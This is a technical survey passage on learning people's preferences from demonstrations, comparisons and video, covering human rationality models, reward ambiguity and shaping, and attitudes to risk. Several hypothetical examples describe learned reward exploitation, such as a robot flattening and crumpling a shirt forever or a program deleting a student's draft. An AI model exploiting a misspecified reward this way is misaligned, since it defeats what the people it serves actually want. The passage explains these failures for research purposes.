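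*Inferring the Unspoken*, the 2026 follow-up by Xu, Yang and colleagues, uses newer models and separates two possible causes of failure, which are not recognising the preference and recognising it but planning badly. The researchers therefore compared three conditions, in which the model planned directly from the demonstrations, stated the preference as a rule before planning, or was given the correct rule. They scored each plan by how many actions had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct it, so leaving out "wash the apple" counts as one error.

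| Model and input | Condition | Errors, storage and placement | Errors, order of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Plan directly | 8.7 | 24.5 |
| | State the rule first | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| | Receive the correct rule | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.5, written action logs | Plan directly | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| | State the rule first | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| | Receive the correct rule | 0.1 | 9.8 |

The correct plans averaged about 16 actions for storage and placement, and 36 for the order of tasks. With the correct rule, both models planned storage almost perfectly, so nearly all the remaining error there came from misjudging the person's preferences. For the order of tasks, planning was also hard. Much of the benefit of stating a rule came from prompting the model to reason about preferences at all. Writing the rule down added a smaller improvement, mostly for the order of tasks.

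Gemini identified the correct preference in 58% of tests and GPT-5.5 in 85%. In the 2025 study, the best results were 43% from video and 77% from action logs, both with versions of GPT-4.

Some of this success owes little to what the model learned about the person. Without any demonstrations, GPT-5.5 still named 82% of the storage and placement preferences, presumably because many of them are common sense. With demonstrations, it named 92%. The order of tasks is a better test of learning from demonstrations. The model's accuracy on task order was 19% without them and 78% with them.

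A rule written in words can apply in a kitchen that looks nothing like the one in the video, and the kitchen's owner can read and correct it. It can also specify the order of steps directly, which a Markovian reward can't do unless the state is enlarged to record earlier steps. But a rule such as "wash fruit before cutting it" doesn't specify how to weigh washing the fruit against other goals, such as not keeping a hungry person waiting while someone else is using the sink. A utility function with suitable features could.

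The demonstrations in both studies are also artificial. The researchers assigned a preference at random and had a scripted program act it out, so every demonstrator followed the preference consistently, whereas people are less consistent. In 2025 the group reported that it was collecting real demonstrations with head-worn devices.

### Progress models, verbal rules and the five questions

| | Yang and colleagues | Chen, Yu and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
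|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What does the robot observe?** | Successful videos without actions | Robot recordings with marked stages | Successful and failed videos with task descriptions | Three demonstrations and a vague instruction |
| **What is the choice set?** | Two frames, though nobody chose between them | None | Two videos, ranked by outcome, task or rewinding | Different ways to carry out the instruction |
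| **How rational are people?** | Always moving towards the goal | Completing the stages in order, with varying skill | Successful runs advance steadily, failed runs need not | Consistent in following their own rule |
| **What form does the utility have?** | A neural network that scores single images | A progress score from 0 to 1, based on recent frames | A progress score from 0 to 1, based on frames from the run so far | A sentence, with no numbers |
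| **Whose utility is it?** | That of whoever made the videos | That of the robot's operators and whoever defined the stages | A mixture of many operators and filmed people | One simulated user's |

The definition of the stages affects which recordings contribute to the score. Chen, Yu and colleagues discarded any recording that did not contain the full sequence of stages they had defined. If that sequence puts the sleeves first, a recording of someone who folds the shirt in half before tucking in the sleeves contributes nothing, however neat the fold.

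## How rational each method takes people to be

To learn people's wants from their actions, a robot needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. This assumption differs across the six cases.

| Case | Choice set | Rule of choice | Source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi routes | Every route to the destination | Noisily rational | Drivers' mistakes, and whatever the features leave out |
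| Seats | The chosen seat and thousands of imagined ones | The chosen seat wins by a margin | None, but slack allows exceptions |
| Folding videos | None stated | Later states are better | None, but slack allows states out of order |
| Demonstrations, then questions | Every possible trajectory, then the ones on screen | Noisily rational, with a separate β for each | Awkward controls, then close calls |
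| Ranked demonstrations | T-REX: pairs of runs. D-REX: none | Bradley–Terry, applied to short clips | T-REX: raters' mistakes, and clips unlike the rest of their run. D-REX: random actions that the program adds |
| Task progress from video | None | Later frames are better | Uneven pace and setbacks |

### One rule for several kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations, comparisons and corrections as noisily rational choices from different sets of options. Their framework also needs a grounding function, which converts the person's choice into a trajectory that a reward function can score. Demonstrations and comparisons need no conversion because their options are already trajectories. In a correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given the robot's arm at that moment. The grounding function converts a push into a trajectory by bending the planned path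 smoothly through the arm's new position while keeping the path's start and end.

The choice set determines what the robot can learn. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates the same path, the robot also learns that the goal is good, because the assumed alternatives include paths that never get there. Like the comparison, a correction gives the robot no information about the goal, because every path it could produce still ends there.

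The taxi model fits this framework exactly, and the sitting study fits it as a limiting case. As β grows, the rule becomes a set of inequalities in which the chosen option scores at least as high as every other, and the sitting study adds a margin and some slack to these. The study's options can be imaginary because the framework allows implicit choice sets.

The framework also lets a robot combine different kinds of evidence, much as DemPref combines demonstrations and answers. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose which kind to ask for, demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons later, which is the order DemPref uses.

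T-REX fits less neatly because a person chooses between two runs when ranking them, but the program then applies that ranking to short clips that nobody compared. In D-REX, nobody chooses between runs, because the program creates the ranking by adding noise.

### What finishing a chore reveals

The video methods fit a model of rational choice worst. A person in a folding video never chooses between the first and last frames, so the researchers use time order instead and treat the later frame as the preferred one.

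A person folding a shirt could stop at any moment, so their choice set might be all the states in which they could have left the shirt. Suppose they start with a flat shirt, fold in the sleeves and then finish the fold. If they knew how the shirt would turn out, finishing shows that they preferred a folded shirt to a flat one, and to one with only its sleeves folded in, by enough to justify the remaining effort. It doesn't show whether they preferred the shirt with its sleeves in to the flat one, because they didn't stop at either.

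This reading supports Shukla and colleagues' assumption that the end of a video is better than the beginning, but it does not support ranking the frames in between. In a 100-frame video, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs of frames include the last frame. The other 98% of the comparisons in Rank2Reward depend on time order alone, as do most of the comparisons behind Kendall's τ in Xie and colleagues' work.

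Progress models therefore assume less about people's judgement than the taxi model does, and more about the steadiness of their work.

### A short-sighted driver

Noisy rationality allows for mistakes, but it assumes that they are random. A mistake that a person makes every time looks like a preference.

Suppose a taxi driver can reach the station by a street or by a motorway.

| Route | First stretch | Rest of the trip | Total |
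|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Motorway | 4 minutes, on the approach road | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |

The driver cares only about time, with a reward of −1 per minute, and doesn't mind motorways. But the driver considers only the first stretch, where the street is 2 minutes faster, and so takes the street with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%.

A robot assumes that a driver chooses between whole routes with noisy rationality. It considers two equally likely hypotheses: the driver doesn't mind motorways, or dislikes them enough to drive 6 extra minutes to avoid one.

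1. If the driver doesn't mind motorways, the street scores −12 and the motorway −9. The model gives the street a probability of 1/(1 + exp(3)), or 5%.
2. If the driver dislikes them, the motorway scores −15, and the street's probability is 95%.
3. After one trip by the street, the odds are 20 to 1 that the driver dislikes motorways.
4. After three such trips, they are about 8,100 to 1.

The robot would now avoid motorways even where they save the driver five minutes. A robot with the right model of the driver would have learned nothing from these trips, because the motorway lies beyond the driver's view. Under both hypotheses, the driver takes the street with a probability of 88%, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. To find out whether this driver minds motorways, the robot would need trips where the motorway begins right at the junction.

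A lower β reduces this error. At 0.02, the value Bıyık and colleagues use for demonstrations, the same three trips give odds of only 1.2 to 1. But trips by a far-sighted driver would then be just as uninformative. The limited horizon in Google's route model does not help either, because it assumes drivers follow the best route beyond the horizon, whereas this driver ignores what lies beyond it.

Bıyık writes that robot demonstrations are rarely close to optimal because remote control is difficult, robots can have many joints and people have cognitive limits. The resulting errors may not be random. If a keyboard makes diagonal movements awkward, everyone who uses it may take the same detour, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) may infer that they prefer it.

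### How much a wrong model costs

How rational real people are is hard to measure because nobody knows their true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people with known rewards and biases. They changed one part at a time of the equation a perfect planner uses to value each state. This produced eight kinds of irrationality, including noisy choice, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control, stronger reactions to losses than to gains, and three forms of short-sightedness.

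They tested these in 20 small, randomly generated Markov decision processes (MDPs), each with 64 possible reward functions. One robot knew which bias the simulated person had, and another assumed noisy rationality with β = 10. They measured log loss, which is −log of the probability that the robot gives to the true reward. In the taxi example, log loss rises from 0.69 before the robot sees any trips to 9.0 after three.

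In the simulations, too, treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring their behaviour altogether. The harm from using the wrong model was much greater than the difference between one bias and another. But the model did not have to be exact. Assuming the right type of bias without knowing its strength often worked much better than assuming noisy rationality, and so did assuming one form of short-sightedness when the person had another.

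If a robot models a person's bias correctly, it can learn more easily from that person than from a rational one. In a simulated motorway merge with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all of them, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake only when the reward gave enough weight to speed. On average, this behaviour gave the robot as much information as ruling out two of the four rewards.

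Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a small error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, because the person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions only at the exact actions in the data.

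Their second theorem is more encouraging. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person.

The error in the model is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities of actions are from the true ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from the condition, which is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less likely to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition, halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. In experiments in grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, with simulated biases and with demonstrations by real people, small errors in the model also did not lead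 to large errors in the reward.

The two studies are compatible because common biases produce large modelling errors. The short-sighted driver takes the street 88% of the time. A model that predicted 80% would have an error of about 0.02, but the noisily rational model predicts 5% even when given the driver's true reward, an error of 2.3. With an error that large, the theorem does not rule out inferring a badly wrong reward.

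The guarantee also doesn't extend to neural networks like those in T-REX. It assumes strong log-concavity, which means that different parameters can't predict the same behaviour, but swapping two of a network's hidden units changes its parameters without changing its predictions. Even when the error in the reward is small, the resulting behaviour may be poor, because some environments magnify small differences between rewards, as Hong and colleagues point out.

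These findings are most serious for IRL from demonstrations, as in the taxi study, because a demonstration reflects how a person plans as well as what they want. Attitudes to risk are another source of error, since most IRL models assume that people care only about the average return. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) cites Skalse and Abate, who warn that such wrong assumptions can seriously reduce a reward's usefulness for explaining, predicting or imitating behaviour.

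### Can behaviour alone reveal the bias?

To avoid the damage done by a wrong model, the robot could try to learn each person's biases along with their preferences. It would need more than their behaviour to do this, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases. Suppose the robot already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. It still can't work out R, because for any reward at all there is some planner that produces the same behaviour. Someone who always folds their shirts might

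- want folded shirts and be good at getting them
- want crumpled shirts and always choose the worst action for that goal
- want nothing and fold by reflex
- want to make exactly those movements, for their own sake.

All four explanations predict the same actions everywhere, so watching the person in more environments doesn't help distinguish them. In ordinary IRL, many rewards also fit the behaviour, but watching an optimal person in enough different environments narrows them down to rewards that differ only in zero point and unit. Here, whatever policy the robot adopts, its loss under some reward that fits the behaviour is at least half the greatest possible loss.

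Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. The reflex explanation is that program plus a reward of zero, so it is nearly as short as an explanation can be.
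3. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back, adds almost nothing to the length. "Wants crumpled shirts and plans as badly as possible" is therefore about as simple as "wants folded shirts and plans well".
4. The explanation most people would accept is probably longer than the reflex one, because it has to record how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

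The last step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. If wants and biases really do produce the behaviour, a long explanation can still be the shortest one available. Reasoning like that in the last step would also suggest that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe. But even if this objection is right, simplicity still does not distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite (step 3).

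The modest assumption that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random is enough to rule out that a person who folds shirts wants them crumpled. D-REX makes this assumption when it ranks noisier runs lower. The 2026 method by Kim and colleagues assumes an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no observation can establish them, and they think the way forward is to find a minimal set. Ruling out odd explanations one at a time would not be enough, because explanations can be combined. A person might fold by reflex in some rooms and for love of the movements in others.

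Evidence about how a person makes decisions could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but Bob is betting confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect him to win because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but knowing how she reached her decision would show which one she is pursuing. This could be checked in a computer program by reading its code, but for a person, someone would first have to work out which brain processes correspond to "cards" and "Bob's confidence".

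### Modest assumptions in practice

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how well rewards can be inferred under modest assumptions about how people plan. The researchers simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. The demonstrators were either optimal or had one of five biases, and half also chose noisily. A neural network learned how each demonstrator planned, on the assumption that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. The researchers then planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward this earned.

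| What the program assumed | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| The demonstrator is noisily rational | 80% |
| Nothing about how good the planning is | 3% |
| The planning is close to optimal, with details to be learned | 86% |
| The true reward is known for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |

The figure in the third row is 3% because, as the theorem shows, nothing stops the program from confusing a reward with its opposite. Starting the network as an optimal planner and then letting it adjust raised the figure to 86%.

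The averages include a case where learning the bias was no better than assuming optimal planning. When demonstrators were short-sighted but did not choose noisily, all three methods earned 81–83%. The neural network also planned imprecisely. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning program earned 98%, compared with 87% for the network with access to known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and recommend combining known human biases with learning from data.

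The assumption that people plan the same way on similar tasks can fail too, for example if someone is still learning to fold. Assuming a specific bias is also risky. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they were too optimistic about time. A program that assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

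In principle, the theorem applies to answers as well as demonstrations, because answering a question is also behaviour. A person might prefer crumpled shirts and always pick the wrong picture. But the assumption needed to rule this out is easier to accept than the one needed for demonstrations, because someone comparing two finished shirts only has to recognise which one they like. They don't have to plan anything or control a robot.

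### Do people add up rewards or judge decisions?

Comparing short clips is harder because they may end before the consequences appear. Christiano and colleagues assume that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits, so the car loses no reward. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape and loses some reward. The first clip has the higher sum, but most people would probably prefer the second.

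Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. If each action has a certain outcome,

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)),

where V* is the return from a state onwards if everything is done as well as possible from there.

Suppose a robot starts five steps from a goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it gets there. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away from it.

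1. Both clips have a sum of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts a 50–50 split.
2. Clip A ends three steps from the goal. Its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0.
3. Clip B ends seven steps away. Its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.
4. Putting regret into the Bradley–Terry rule gives clip A a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−4)), or 98%.

Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare clips by regret, a program with unlimited answers can recover a reward that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. This is not guaranteed if people compare clips by summed reward, partly because adding the same amount to every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length. For example, rewards of −1 and +1 per step predict the same answers, but −1 sends the robot straight to the goal, while +1 keeps it away for as long as possible.

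The researchers also collected comparisons from people in a grid world where the outcome of every action was certain. Regret predicted these comparisons better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce behaviour closer to what people wanted. This result fits evidence cited by Jeon and colleagues that people reward or punish a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected.

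*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if people answer by regret but the program assumes they add up rewards, the program learns the optimal advantage, which measures how much each action loses compared with the best one. In the example, it would learn 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. A robot that maximises these values still walks to the goal. But when the clips are equally long, the program can add a constant to every step's value without changing how well the values fit people's answers. Adding 1.5 gives 1.5 and −0.5. The robot then gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, so it does best by pacing for ever.

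This problem affects Christiano and colleagues' method and T-REX most, because both learn from short clips. DemPref is largely unaffected, because regret and summed reward predict the same answers when two trajectories begin in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

Switching to regret has two drawbacks. First, the program needs V*, so it has to work out the best behaviour for each reward it considers. Comparisons were attractive partly because they avoided that work. Second, regret assumes more about the people who answer. To prefer the scraped car, they must foresee the crash, and Knox and colleagues accept that people will do this less reliably where they have little expertise. Short-sighted people would misjudge clips for the same reason that the short-sighted driver picks the wrong road.

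A 2023 method called contrastive preference learning reduces the first drawback by learning a policy directly from people's answers. But *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler and so much research already uses it. The study leaves the model unchanged and tries to influence people to compare clips the way the program assumes. Knox and colleagues had suspected that this was possible. People who see someone buy a lottery ticket and win can approve of the result or disapprove of the decision, and training or the wording of the question may determine which they report.

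## What kind of utility function can be recovered

Many utility functions may fit the data equally well, even if a robot has unlimited data and exactly the right model of how people choose. How many fit depends on the kind of data, and whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the robot will use the recovered function.

### From order to size

If someone compares a neatly folded T-shirt, a half-folded one and a crumpled one and never makes a mistake, their choices reveal only an ordinal utility. Asking again adds no information, because the answers never change.

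A person who sometimes makes mistakes when comparing options reveals more about their utility function than one who never does. Suppose they pick the neat shirt over the half-folded one 73% of the time, and the half-folded one over the crumpled one 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps in utility are about 1 and 3. People choose less consistently when two options are close in utility, so their inconsistency measures the size of the gap. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that noisy comparisons of this kind determine a reward more closely than perfect ones do.

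The proof assumes that the robot sees each comparison many times. As Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, real datasets usually contain each pair only once, so the model has to learn the size of a utility gap by generalising across similar pairs.

Perfect answers can also reveal the relative sizes of rewards if rewards add up over time. Someone who always prefers a clip with one good fold to one with two smoothing strokes must value the fold more than twice as much as a stroke. How much the answers reveal depends on the environment. At best, perfect comparisons of clips determine everything about the rewards except their unit. At worst, they determine only the order of the rewards and which are positive, negative or zero.

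### Why the scale depends on the noise

As with the taxi weights, the data can't separate the unit of the scale from the amount of noise. Researchers therefore usually fix the noise in advance, as in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026).

The shape of the noise matters more, because it changes the relative sizes of the utility gaps. The Bradley–Terry model follows if each utility gets a random error from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents alongside Bradley–Terry. Suppose a person picks neat over half-folded 73% of the time, and half-folded over crumpled 99.9% of the time. The utility gap between half-folded and crumpled is then about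 seven times the gap between neat and half-folded under Bradley–Terry, but only five times under Thurstone–Mosteller.

That difference can change what a robot does. Suppose a fast technique produces a neat shirt 85% of the time and a crumpled one otherwise, while a slow technique always produces a half-folded one. Under Bradley–Terry, the fast technique is worth the risk only if it succeeds at least 87% of the time, so the robot would choose the slow one. Under Thurstone–Mosteller, the threshold is 83%, so it would choose the fast one.

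Data can distinguish the two models in principle, but not easily. If someone prefers A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time and Thurstone–Mosteller predicts 89%. Detecting a difference that small would take several thousand answers.

Whitfill and Slocum, who study language models, object to inferring importance from choice frequencies. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry treats the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much they would hypothetically pay for an improvement, and collected over 25,000 answers. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which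 text people preferred. This shows that the amounts contain consistent information, though a model trained on amounts has an obvious advantage at predicting them.

Response times are another source of evidence, since people tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, show that recovering preferences from noisy choices alone requires assumptions about the noise, but that adding response times removes this need under a fairly simple condition. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea. It sorts each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and fits utilities with larger differences for faster answers. It never compares times between people, because some people answer more slowly than others. In tests with simulated choices and response times, it matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% as much data.

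### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has a further ambiguity, because a demonstrator's action depends on everything it leads to and not just on its immediate reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show how to change a reward without changing the best policy. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

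F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is potential-based shaping. If the task has an end, the final state gets a potential of 0.

For example, suppose a shirt can be crumpled, flat or folded, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The original reward is 10 for folding the shirt and 0 for everything else. The flat state has a potential of 20, and the other two states have a potential of 0.

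| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Flatten the crumpled shirt | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 |
| Fold the flat shirt | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Leave the shirt flat | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 |
| Crumple the flat shirt | 0 | 0 + 0 − 20 = −20 |
| Leave the shirt crumpled | 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward looks like that of someone who loves flat shirts and hates folding them. But the best policy is the same:

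1. Starting from a crumpled shirt, flattening and then folding earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward, and 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9 under the shaped one. Leaving it crumpled earns 0 under both.
2. Starting from a flat shirt, folding earns 10 under the original reward and −10 under the shaped one.
3. Leaving the shirt flat for ever earns 0 under the original reward, and −2 − 1.8 − 1.62 − … = −20 under the shaped one. Folding is therefore better by 10 in both cases.

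This works for any potentials because the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ(s₀), the amount subtracted on leaving the starting state, remains, and it is the same for every plan.

We can't tell the two rewards apart from demonstrations, even if the demonstrator is noisily rational, but we might be able to from comparisons. If someone compares a clip of folding the shirt with a clip of leaving it flat by adding up the rewards in each, they would choose folding under the original reward (10 against 0) and leaving it flat under the shaped one (−2 against −10). If people judge clips by regret instead, folding has a regret of 0 and leaving the shirt flat has a regret of 1 under both rewards, so their answers would be the same.

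Ng, Harada and Russell also prove the converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplying by a positive number can change which policy is best in some environment. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes researchers who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. Similarly, a robot that is rewarded for every increase in task progress but not penalised for setbacks could fold and unfold the same sleeve for ever.

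### How much each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues classify the ambiguities that remain even with unlimited data from people who follow the assumed model exactly. Besides shaping, these include the rewards for moves that can never happen, which the data never determine. Reward can also often be redistributed among an action's outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Suppose pulling a sleeve flattens the shirt 80% of the time and tangles it 20% of the time. Rewards of 10 for flattening and 0 for tangling average 8, and so do rewards of 0 for flattening and 40 for tangling.

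| Data | What remains open, besides moves that can't happen |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Shaping, and redistribution between outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential for every starting state |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | The unit at least, and at most everything except order and sign |
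| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | The unit, and shaping with the same potential for every starting state |

The noisy rows leave no freedom in the unit only because the model fixes β in advance.

Comparisons of whole trajectories provide all the information that demonstrations do, and more. The demonstration in DemPref would therefore be redundant if people could answer unlimited comparison questions, but in practice it reduces the number they need to answer.

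The taxi study belongs in the second row. On a road map, adding 2 to the reward of every road into a junction and subtracting 2 from the reward of every road out of it doesn't change which route is best. Ziebart and colleagues' model mostly rules out such changes because its 22 features can't single out one junction. The Google Maps model has a parameter for nearly every road segment, so it can represent these changes, which makes its individual parameters harder to interpret.

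### When the ambiguity matters

An ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. For a robot that plans perfectly in the environment where it learned, most of the ambiguities in the table are harmless. The main exception is the ambiguity left by error-free comparisons. They show only the order of preference, but a robot also needs to know how strong the preferences are to weigh uncertain outcomes.

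Robots don't always plan perfectly, though. With the shaped reward, a robot that looks only one step ahead will flatten the shirt and then leave it flat, because −2 is better than −10.

A new environment can cause trouble even for a perfect planner. Suppose the table is now slippery, and pulling a sleeve tangles the shirt 60% of the time. If the reward is 10 for flattening and 0 for tangling, pulling is worth 4 on average. If the reward is 0 for flattening and 40 for tangling, pulling is worth 24. A robot with a careful alternative worth 7 would stop pulling in the first case and keep pulling in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with this ambiguity, an action's average reward can take any value wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

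Redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and action, not on the outcome. But then shaping is no longer safe in a new environment. Suppose the robot has learned a reward of 18 for each attempt to flatten the shirt, and on the slippery table an attempt works half the time. Failed attempts are rewarded too, so the robot collects an average of 36 by the time the shirt is flat. It loses only 20 by crumpling the shirt again, so its best plan is to keep flattening and crumpling the shirt forever and never fold it. Under the original reward, it would keep trying until the shirt was flat and then fold it.

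Watching a person on the slippery table would expose the error, because they would fold the shirt once it was flat. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), demonstrations in as few as two environments can be enough to learn a transferable reward if the environments' transition probabilities differ in the right ways. The paper's program first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then in whichever one should reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The guarantee assumes that an engineer has supplied the right features.

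Even when a reward is taught in only one environment, the choice of environment affects whether the reward works elsewhere. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids with the same features but different layouts. A reward taught in one grid works in both, but a reward taught in the other may fail when the robot moves to the first.

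### Utility under risk

The standard account of choice under risk is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It requires a person's preferences between gambles to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
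- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is.

If all four hold, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. It is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

The standard gamble measures this function. A person chooses between €1,000 for certain and a gamble that pays €5,000 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The utility of €0 is set at 0 and that of €5,000 at 1, so if the person is indifferent when p is 40%, the utility of €1,000 is 0.4. It would be 0.2 for someone who cared only about the average amount of money. People's answers are noisy too, and *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) estimates the amount of noise together with the utility.

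Instead of assuming that people ignore risk, as most IRL does, Lazzati and Metelli separate the task from the person's attitude to risk. The reward r describes the task, and a utility function U describes how much the person values each possible total. The person chooses the policy that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

where H is the number of steps. U always increases, and its values at the lowest and highest possible totals are fixed. If U is a straight line, this is ordinary IRL. If U flattens out as the total grows, the person avoids risk, and if it gets steeper, they seek it. When nothing is left to chance, U makes no difference to behaviour.

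When the utility function U is curved, the best action can depend on past winnings. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, someone chooses between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Suppose the gamble pays off 40% of the time and U is the square root of total winnings. The certain €50 is then the better choice for someone who has won nothing so far, while the gamble is better for someone who has already won €1,000.

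| Winnings so far | Expected utility of €50 | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 7.07 | 4.90 |
| €1,000 | 32.40 | 32.54 |

A person may take €50 if they have won nothing so far, but gamble instead if they have already won €1,000. The state and the available actions are the same in both cases, so no Markovian policy can describe this behaviour. An engineer could add past winnings to the state, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli limit this number by rounding the rewards.

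Lazzati and Metelli assume that r is known and try to learn U. Behaviour in a single environment is not enough to identify U. Someone who has won nothing so far and takes the €50 could have a square-root utility or a more cautious cube-root utility. If the gamble paid off 60% of the time, that person would take it with the square-root utility but not with the cube-root one. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities can fit all the behaviour in one environment and still have no best policy in common after the transition probabilities or the rewards change.

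Observing a person in more environments narrows the possible choices of U, much as varying p does in the standard gamble. Knowing the person's best policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards would determine U completely, but nobody could collect that much data. Learning r and U together is still an open problem.

### Ten people out of fifteen

To see whether people behave this way, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab about a game with four levels and five moves. On each move, a player can stay at the same level for a fixed payment, take double the payment with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level, or take nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up. At the top level, the fixed payment is €500 and the double payment is €1,000. The participants knew all the rules and said what they would do at various levels and stages, with various amounts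 already won.

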